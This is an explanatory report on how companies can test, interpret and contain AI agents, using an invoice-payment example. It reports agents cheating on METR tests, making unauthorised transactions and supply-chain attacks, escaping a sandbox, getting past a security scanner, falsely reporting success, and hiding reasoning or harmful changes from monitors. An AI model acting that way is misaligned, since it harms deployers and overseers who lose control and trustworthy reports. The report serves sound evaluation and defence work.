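GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, according to Engadget. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 5.2 points higher, which would be about 64.5 percent. OpenAI also claims the best result on Harvey LAB-AA, where a model must find facts in legal documents and produce work that meets every requirement of a brief. On GDPval v2, which covers long projects in fields such as consulting and finance, OpenAI reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra.

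OpenAI chose these figures for a product announcement, and GDPval v2 is its own internal benchmark. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a company can't calculate from them how often an agent will fail on its invoices. A benchmark with difficult projects may understate how well an agent handles routine work. A high average is also weak evidence that the agent will do the same task correctly every time.

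OpenAI's workplace safety tests are more relevant to a finance team. The testers placed models in realistic applications for email, sales and project management, and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar records. Each task had a safe way to complete it. OpenAI found unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant results for Sol and 6.8 percent for Astra. When the testers added a policy describing when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4 percent for Sol and 4.3 percent for Astra.

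Because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. They are still a reason not to treat a confirmation policy in the agent's instructions as a guarantee. The tests also show that a rate of zero does not rule out a harm. Astra caused no service disruption without the confirmation policy but did so in 0.3 percent of results with it, and the policy probably did not increase the risk.

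Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes.

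The researchers ran each task five times and turned off random sampling where the models allowed it. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. Their consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. It equals 1 if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. An agent that fails every task one time in ten would score 0.64, while an agent that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest would score 1.

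Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of model releases, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. Some models also did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

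The most capable models broke fewer rules in customer service, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Recent models' stated confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones. A company that has its agent refer low-confidence invoices to a clerk might therefore still miss many errors.

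The study is limited because it used one harness per benchmark and an AI model to judge violations. It also does not show whether Astra is more consistent, because the newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5.5.

### Time horizons

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, publishes one of the best-known measures of what agents can do. It gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the agent runs.

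METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used. It also calculates 80 percent horizons, which are shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks. An agent still fails one time in five at the 80 percent horizon, which would be far too often for payments.

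These estimates become uncertain when a model solves most of the hardest tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimates also depend on statistical choices. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for models as those taking 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in the horizon can represent very different amounts of progress.

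For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. Sol exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) calculated three values:

- Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
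- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. A company that cared only about finished work might prefer the highest value, but that value includes the kind of behaviour the company would not want from an agent with access to its accounts. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

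METR published an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models on work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly where software could check the answer but were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

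### When the test tasks differ from the work

The rule of three assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of the invoices the agent will receive. Last year's invoices may include none from a supplier the company starts using in March. 1,000 test invoices from only 20 suppliers with standard layouts might also provide far less evidence than 1,000 varied ones, because the agent would probably handle all invoices with the same layout the same way.

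Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Lee points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear answers, while office work often depends on other people and changing goals. An invoice may be hard to process because a manager agreed a discount by telephone, and a test built from documents alone would leave that out.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He concludes that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Real tasks include unclear requests and missing files, so the gap may partly reflect working conditions as well as the models' ability. But a deployer needs to test how a model handles those conditions.

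The test itself can be wrong. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including incorrect answers in the scoring key. Rabanser and colleagues removed those 24 tasks, and average success rose significantly. A company that scores its agent against past payments could have the same problem, since some of those payments may have been mistakes that nobody noticed.

### When the model changes

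A test that finds no problems is evidence about the specific model tested. Providers replace models often, and a deployer may switch to a new one to save money or because the old one is no longer available. Even the same model name may refer to different versions, since OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that a new model can reverse a test result. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted attack route. In every run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of the target systems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after Sol, succeeded in every run it completed.

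The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position, OpenAI's safeguards were off and no security team was defending the network. These conditions limit what the test can show about real companies. But a company that had tested its defences only against Sol could have judged them sufficient, and a change of model could have made that judgement wrong within weeks.

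A new model can also be worse than the previous one in one respect while being better in others. Deployers therefore need to repeat their tests when the model changes, even if the provider reports better scores. They also need to repeat them when the agent's instructions, its tools or the format of the company's records change.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking for statements such as "this may be an evaluation" in the model's chain of thought. This method misses any awareness that the model does not put into words.

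Apollo found such statements in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's runs at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for testing and considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

If an agent can recognise tests, the upper bound from the rule of three can be far too low. Suppose the agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only 500 of the company's 1,000 clean runs would then show how it handles real work, and the upper bound would double to 0.6 percent, or 3,000 bad payments a year. If it recognised every test, the company would have learned nothing about how the agent behaves in real use.

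A model may mention a test without behaving differently because of it. OpenAI tried to distinguish mentioning a test from acting on it by simulating real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had Sol and Astra continue each one from the same point, while another model imitated the tools' responses. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's.

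Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, although unstated awareness might. The simulation was fairly realistic: a judging model asked to pick the original from two runs chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart.

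A company can do the same by replaying its own invoices with their original emails, typing errors and incomplete records. Invented suppliers with names like "Test Vendor 1" would make the test easier for the agent to recognise, and probably easier to pass.

### AISI's simulated attacks

Evaluation awareness can also make an agent look worse than it is, because a model may take risks if it believes nothing is real. This possibility makes it harder to interpret the results of AISI's test of whether Astra stays within scope, published in September 2026.

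AISI gave models difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool's responses, so the agents could not reach any real system. AISI then looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. These attacks were outside the assigned tasks.

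According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so customers should not expect the same rates.

OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure from AISI's work, 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12 percent. The card came out several weeks before AISI's post, while AISI was still running follow-up experiments, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test. The card also reports that attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs after AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds.

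Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had identified the reply as automated in its chain of thought. A company could create a similar situation with an out-of-office message or a ticket system that automatically acknowledges every request.

AISI found unsanctioned attacks more often with Astra than with earlier OpenAI models, but most of OpenAI's own tests suggested Astra was better at staying within its scope. In one of them, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the scope. Sol made substantial attacks on that target in 55.4 percent of runs at the maximum reasoning setting, and Astra made none. Both results could be accurate. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model might score worse partly because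 more of its attempts succeed. The two tests also tempted the models in different ways, and good behaviour in one setting may not extend to another.

OpenAI acknowledges that seeing no attacks in its test does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. In another test, OpenAI had models continue a job after meeting a barrier such as an access error. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI's other safeguards were off.

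### Failures that tests missed and failures they caught

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could work on difficult problems for very long periods and had disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model then behaved in unwanted ways that no existing test had captured.

In one case, employees asked an AI model to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat app. The benchmark's instructions, however, were to submit results to a public website. The model followed those instructions, and after about an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox and published its work. Earlier models had given up at this step. A test that ended after 20 minutes would have shown the same good behaviour from all of them.

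In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and found a way past a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that each action in such a run can look acceptable even if the whole sequence is not. Many of the company's controls had checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that examines the whole run. When it replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention after several weeks. These results are OpenAI's own assessment, and tests built from past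 failures are best at finding failures of the same kind.

OpenAI's internal tests found problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. The model sometimes continued beyond its authorised scope without asking the user and did not always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

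The model had also improved at finishing tasks without stopping early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The shelved model could have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that measured only completed work.

The two cases differ in what OpenAI knew to look for. By September, it had seen several agents exceed their scope and was testing for that behaviour directly. A test that finds a violation proves that the model can commit it, but a clean result does not show how the model behaves in situations nobody thought to test. Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision is some evidence that it took the results seriously. Press accounts of the decision do not include failure rates, so a deployer could not use them to compare the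 shelved model with the one it already had.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. A company considering it for invoices would want to remove the delivery record from some test cases and check whether the agent mentions the missing record in its closing message.

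## What can be known about why an agent acted

A test or an audit may show that an agent wrongly paid an invoice but not why, and the company needs the reason to choose a remedy. Suppose the furniture supplier sends a $9,600 invoice for eighty chairs, with "FINAL NOTICE" printed across the top. The purchase order is also for eighty chairs, but the warehouse has recorded receiving only forty. The agent should refer the invoice to a clerk, but it pays in full.

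If the agent misread the delivery record, better document-reading software might fix the problem. If it read the record correctly and paid because the invoice looked urgent, that software would not help, and any supplier could get paid early by printing the same two words.

### Four records of one payment

To investigate why an agent acted, a company can examine the agent's own report, the log of tool calls, the model's chain of thought and the model's internal activity.

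The agent's report is its closing message, "Invoice matched and paid." This is false, because the delivery was forty chairs short. The log shows that the agent opened the invoice, found the order, retrieved a delivery record for forty chairs and then requested a payment of $9,600, so the correct number was in the model's context. In the chain of thought, the model wrote that the other forty chairs had probably arrived and that the warehouse had not entered them yet, but it did not mention the final notice. The internal activity is the numbers the model computed as it generated each piece of text. Whatever led the model to pay must be somewhere in those numbers, but nobody at the company can see them.

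| Source | What it records | Who can usually see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | The model's account of the run | Deployer | It may claim work the agent did not do, or omit a problem |
| Log of tool calls | Each action and its result | Deployer, if the product provides it | The same actions can have different reasons |
| Chain of thought | Text the model wrote as it worked | Provider; the deployer may get all of it, a summary or nothing | It may omit an influence or give a reason that was not the cause |
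| Internal activity | Numbers computed inside the model | Provider, or anyone running a model with published weights | Researchers may misread what the numbers represent |

Agent products differ in what they show deployers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents. Ten provided detailed records of actions with a visible chain of thought, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool calls. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit.

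### False reports of success

An agent's own report of its work is the easiest evidence to get and the least reliable. OpenAI tested how often its models misrepresented their work on coding tasks, for example by falsely claiming to have completed an action, checked a result or left a job running in the background. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where the task required a search tool that was not working, Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

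OpenAI chose the coding tasks to tempt the models and left out the standing instructions that its own products use to discourage false reports, so the results don't measure how often customers receive such reports. They do show that a newer model can make far fewer of them, but GPT-6.2 Astra's less complete reports suggest that the trend may not continue.

Asking the agent afterwards why it acted may not help. When Apollo's testers questioned Astra about the data labels it had falsified, it sometimes repeated the false claims or left them uncorrected. Even without deception, a model asked "Why did you pay this?" generates a new explanation from the text in its context. That explanation may be no better informed about the real cause than one from an outsider reading the same log.

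A company can make the agent's closing message more useful by requiring it to state facts that other software can check. If the message has to give the quantities on the invoice, order and delivery record, a simple program can compare them with the originals. In the case of the chairs, the program would find either a false quantity in the message or a mismatch that the agent should have referred to a clerk.

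### What a log can establish

The log is better evidence of what happened, if the harness writes it and the agent cannot change it. It would also matter as legal evidence if the supplier disputed the payment. But it rarely shows why the agent acted. The log of the chair payment would be the same whether the model overlooked the number forty or noticed and dismissed it.

OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Someone who sees only the model's actions may conclude that it lacks the ability. OpenAI expects that observing actions is enough to detect many highly destructive acts, but not subtler misbehaviour that resembles an honest mistake.

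Harmful actions can also look like ordinary work. OpenAI told Astra to complete a genuine coding task in a copy of OpenAI's systems while secretly carrying out a harmful one. In one run, Astra described the harmful change as a limited, permitted test, and a monitoring model with access to the whole run did not flag it. Astra rarely succeeded in this way, and its evasion rate was close to zero when the monitor had access to the full run and was set to flag anything suspicious. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much worse on this test, probably because a model can act without mentioning the action in its reasoning, but not without making a tool call.

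### Stated reasons and causes

The agent's stated reason for paying was that the missing chairs had probably arrived. This was a cause of the payment if the agent would have been less likely to pay without it. That may be true, but the company cannot establish it by reading the stated reason.

The company can run an experiment instead. Suppose it processes the invoice 100 times in a copy of its payment system, and the agent pays in 30 runs. It then removes the words "FINAL NOTICE", changes nothing else and repeats the test, and the agent pays in 2 runs. The words, which did not appear in the chain of thought, raised the chance of payment from about 2 percent to about 30 percent. If they never stop the agent from making a payment it would otherwise have made, then about 28 of every 30 payments on invoices like this one would not have happened without them.

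This method works without access to the model's reasoning, but someone has to suspect the right cause first. The supplier's name, the date or an earlier email could also have influenced the payment, and testing each one takes its own set of runs. The experiment gives only a probability for invoices of this kind, so it cannot prove that the notice caused the original payment, which might have been one of the few that would have happened without it.

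A chain of thought can influence what the agent does, because the model generates its next action partly from the text it has already written. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The reasoning shaped the answer on some tasks, but on others the model would have given much the same answer without it.

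### Experiments with hints

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately states the factors that influenced the model's output. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The six kinds of hint included an answer suggested by the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer that appeared to come from the grading system. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

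According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 percent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete. When Anthropic rewarded models for answers that matched the hints, the models learned to use the hints more often but acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

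These percentages depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model not trained in extended reasoning. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

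Young repeated Anthropic's design with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that presented an answer as one they had given earlier (35.5 percent) or as the user's opinion (53.9 percent). An invoice agent might be similarly unlikely to mention that it followed a manager's casual remark or its own earlier decision about a supplier.

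The rates also depend on who or what judges the text. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. If a deployer's product shows only the final answer, the missing acknowledgement may be in thinking text that the provider keeps. These percentages come from exam questions, which are very different from invoices, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages in accounts payable.

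### Measuring monitorability

A chain of thought can reveal an agent's misbehaviour even if it is incomplete. If the model writes that it is going to invent a delivery record, a reader can spot the problem without knowing every influence on that decision. Monitorability is the extent to which a person or another model can detect such behaviour from the available evidence.

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a second model, the monitor, part or all of a run and asking it a question about what the first model did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answers with known facts. The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of misbehaviour and clears 80 percent of honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero, because it clears none of the honest ones.

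Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor saw only the chain of thought and when it saw the whole run. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains that often omit the evidence a monitor needs, and some are empty or almost empty. Much of the gap disappeared with longer chains.

Some of the gap remained, however. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion, the same problem as with the final notice on the invoice. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a way of cheating as a normal reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment.

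Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. This was partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, where both models secretly passed on confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid the figures less skilfully.

OpenAI also tests how well models can control their chains of thought, for example when told to avoid certain words. A model with this ability might be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. Among chains of similar length, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly.

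A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning has no need to disguise that reasoning in its text. Astra can do much more than earlier models without a chain of thought. Tests by AISI suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so harder tasks should still leave some visible reasoning. A chain of thought may therefore reveal least about easy, routine work, such as matching invoices to orders, which companies most want to delegate.

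OpenAI has not established why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the chains of thought to any significant extent, and quite confident that a change in the model's architecture was not the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a model repeatedly and so allow more computation without more text. Several safety experts told the magazine their main worry was that other companies might follow OpenAI and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

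### Explicit deception and declining monitorability

Two of OpenAI's findings appear to conflict. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that models trying to deceive automated graders were "highly explicit" about it in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, stated that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

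Both can be true. The incident involved Sol and an internal research model working on extremely difficult tasks that required long reasoning. Astra is a different model, and its monitorability falls most when its chains of reasoning are short.

The August finding also has a selection problem. OpenAI found much of the misbehaviour by searching chains of thought, and that search could easily have missed a model that deceived a grader without writing about it. "Highly explicit" therefore describes the cases OpenAI found and cannot be used to estimate how much of all deception appears in chains of thought.

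OpenAI says the September finding rests largely on tests in which testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring. It also points to other tests in which Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol. But Astra's monitorability scores were also lower when nobody had asked it to hide anything. In the simulation of past Codex tasks, Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol, but OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so some of that improvement could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. Reduced visibility probably does not explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in tests that checked its actions, such as the workplace tests for unauthorised transactions.

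An incriminating chain of thought is strong evidence that an agent misbehaved, but a clean one is weaker evidence that it behaved well. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of runs and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the chains of thought reveal the misbehaviour in 80 percent of those bad runs, about 0.2 percent of the runs with clean chains are still bad. If a new model misbehaves just as often but its chains reveal only 40 percent of the bad runs, the figure rises to about 0.6 percent. The company would see half as many alarms and might conclude that the agent had improved.

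### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. One method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise a particular pattern in them. For the chair payment, researchers could train a probe to distinguish runs in which the model had clearly registered a short delivery from runs with a complete one, then apply it to the disputed run. If the probe detected a short delivery, a simple misreading would be a less likely explanation.

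A positive result would show that the model had represented the shortage, but not that this information affected the payment. To test that, researchers would have to change the relevant numbers and see whether the model still paid. The probe might also have learned something else that distinguished the two sets of runs, such as the length of the delivery record.

Young cites research that looked inside models for information, missing from the chain of thought, about whether an answer was correct. Such methods might eventually detect influences that do not appear in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating, but the production monitor it described in September 2026 reads inputs, chains of thought, tool calls and outputs.

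A deployer cannot use these methods on a model whose internal activity only the provider can see. A company running a model with public weights has that access, but it would also need specialists and a large set of runs in which it already knew what had happened. It would have to recheck the probe whenever the model changed. For now, most deployers can benefit from interpretability only if a provider uses it and publishes the results, which may not cover the deployer's own tools and instructions.

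### What providers disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined how much providers publish about their agents. Their index covers agents available at the end of 2025, including chat products, browser agents and platforms for building business agents. For each agent, they looked for public information on eight safety topics, such as testing by outsiders. They found none for 135 of the 240 combinations of agent and topic, or 56 percent. For business platforms, the share was 66 percent.

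Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Business platforms more often publish certificates showing that they follow recognised data security standards. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside company tested the security of its Breeze agents, but HubSpot does not publish the methods or results. Such a certificate may be good evidence of how a provider protects customer data, but it is little help in predicting whether an agent will pay for chairs that never arrived.

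An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so a provider may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, which would leave out many invoice agents, and it predates Astra. A deployer may be able to get more information by requesting it under a confidentiality agreement.

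### Employees are opaque too

On one view, an agent's opacity is no reason to treat it differently from an employee, because companies already rely on people whose minds they cannot read. A clerk who pays for forty missing chairs may not know why she did it, and she may sincerely give a wrong explanation. Companies manage this with references, approvals and audits, which don't require them to understand how her brain works.

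A company can rely on an employee without being able to explain every decision that person makes. It partly makes up for this opacity with track records and sanctions, but these may be less effective for agents. Agents can also all make the same error, which a team of clerks usually does not.

A clerk's ten years of careful work are good evidence of how she will work next month, because she will be the same person and her habits usually change slowly. An agent's record loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model. Agents are easier to test, though, because a company can run the same disputed invoice through one 100 times, with and without the final notice. A clerk would remember the invoice after the first attempt.

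Sanctions give employees a reason to behave well even when nobody knows their motives. A clerk who invents a delivery record may lose her job and face prosecution. A company can withdraw an agent, but there is little reason to think the threat of withdrawal restrains an agent as the threat of dismissal restrains a clerk. Providers can penalise bad behaviour during training, and the better results for Astra suggest that training can help. But the deployer does not control that training, and the provider can penalise only the behaviour it detects. Sanctions are also imperfect for people, since some employees still commit fraud.

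Shared errors are the most important difference for a company that uses many agents. Suppose each of 100 clerks has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a new payment rule. If their mistakes are independent, about one clerk will get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is tiny. If 100 copies of one model replace them, and the model has a 1 percent chance of consistently misunderstanding the rule, the expected number of mistaken workers is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are wrong at once. Clerks can share mistakes too, for instance after a bad training course, but they are more likely than copies of a model to disagree and ask questions.

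Shared errors also weaken checks by a second agent. If two agents each miss 2 percent of faulty invoices independently, both will miss only 0.04 percent. If they miss the same invoices, the figure remains 2 percent. Buying the agents from different vendors may not solve this, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The concentration does make testing easier, because there are fewer models to examine, and a provider can correct a fault in one of them for thousands of companies at once.

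## What a sandbox contains and what it lets through

A company that cannot predict or explain an agent's behaviour can still limit what the agent's code can access. Suppose the invoice agent writes a short program to extract the figures from a PDF. On an ordinary office computer, that program could also read the salary files, shut down other software or send a document to any address on the internet. In a well-configured sandbox, it can access little besides the PDF.

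### How a sandbox limits an agent's code

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the operating system for actions such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data over a network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles these requests, which are called system calls. A sandbox restricts which system calls the agent's code can make and what it can reach with them.

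The company might let the code open files in only two folders, one containing the day's invoices and an empty one for its results. Limits on processes, which are running programs, keep the code from inspecting or stopping other software and can cap the memory it uses. Network limits usually allow outgoing connections only to approved addresses. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, can apply finer rules to each request, such as letting the agent read a supplier's price list but not place an order.

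A list of approved addresses is safer than a list of banned ones. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains why in its design principles. If the company forgets to approve an address the agent needs, the agent's request fails and someone soon notices. But everything keeps working if the company forgets to ban a dangerous address, so the mistake may never be discovered.

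### Containers, software kernels and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host.

A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and network connections, but the code still uses the host's kernel. Containers are quick to start and very common. Their weakness, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, is that a bug in the shared kernel affects every container on the machine. Code that exploits the bug might escape its container and reach the others.

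Other sandboxes put a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. The best known is gVisor, which *Caging the Agents* (2026) uses in a design for AI agents in healthcare. gVisor intercepts every system call from the agent's container and filters the code's access to the host, so a bug in the host's kernel is harder to reach.

A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Code that took control of that kernel would still have to break through the simulated hardware to reach the host. Full virtual machines can be slow to start, so many agent sandboxes use stripped-down versions called micro-VMs. *Tracekit Box* puts the start-up time of one micro-VM, Firecracker, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own machine.

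Some researchers want to protect the controls from the agent as well. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent one virtual machine and placing its controls in another, with the computer's hardware keeping the two apart. An agent that took over its own machine would still have to break into the second one to switch off its monitoring. The researchers have tested a prototype on a small development board.

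A stronger barrier doesn't change what the network settings allow. A virtual machine with an open internet connection lets out the same traffic as a container with one.

### The condition for containment

A sandbox contains an agent only if every route by which the agent can affect the outside passes through a check that the agent cannot avoid or alter. The invoice agent's routes include the files its code writes, its network connections, the payment tool and its messages to the finance team. A sandbox around the code covers the files and connections, but the payments and messages need a separate check.

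Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot leak the data to the program's owner. One obvious leak he listed is writing to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, the program could encode information in the bill for its services, or vary its demands on the computer in a pattern that another program could detect from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

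Lampson proposed that a confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program, would be the simplest solution, but he found it "quite impractical" because even opening a file involves the operating system. Under his rule, if an agent can contact a server that downloads software and has internet access, the company has to secure that server as carefully as the sandbox.

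Saltzer and Schroeder's general rule, which they called complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. They also advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share, because each one could let information pass between users.

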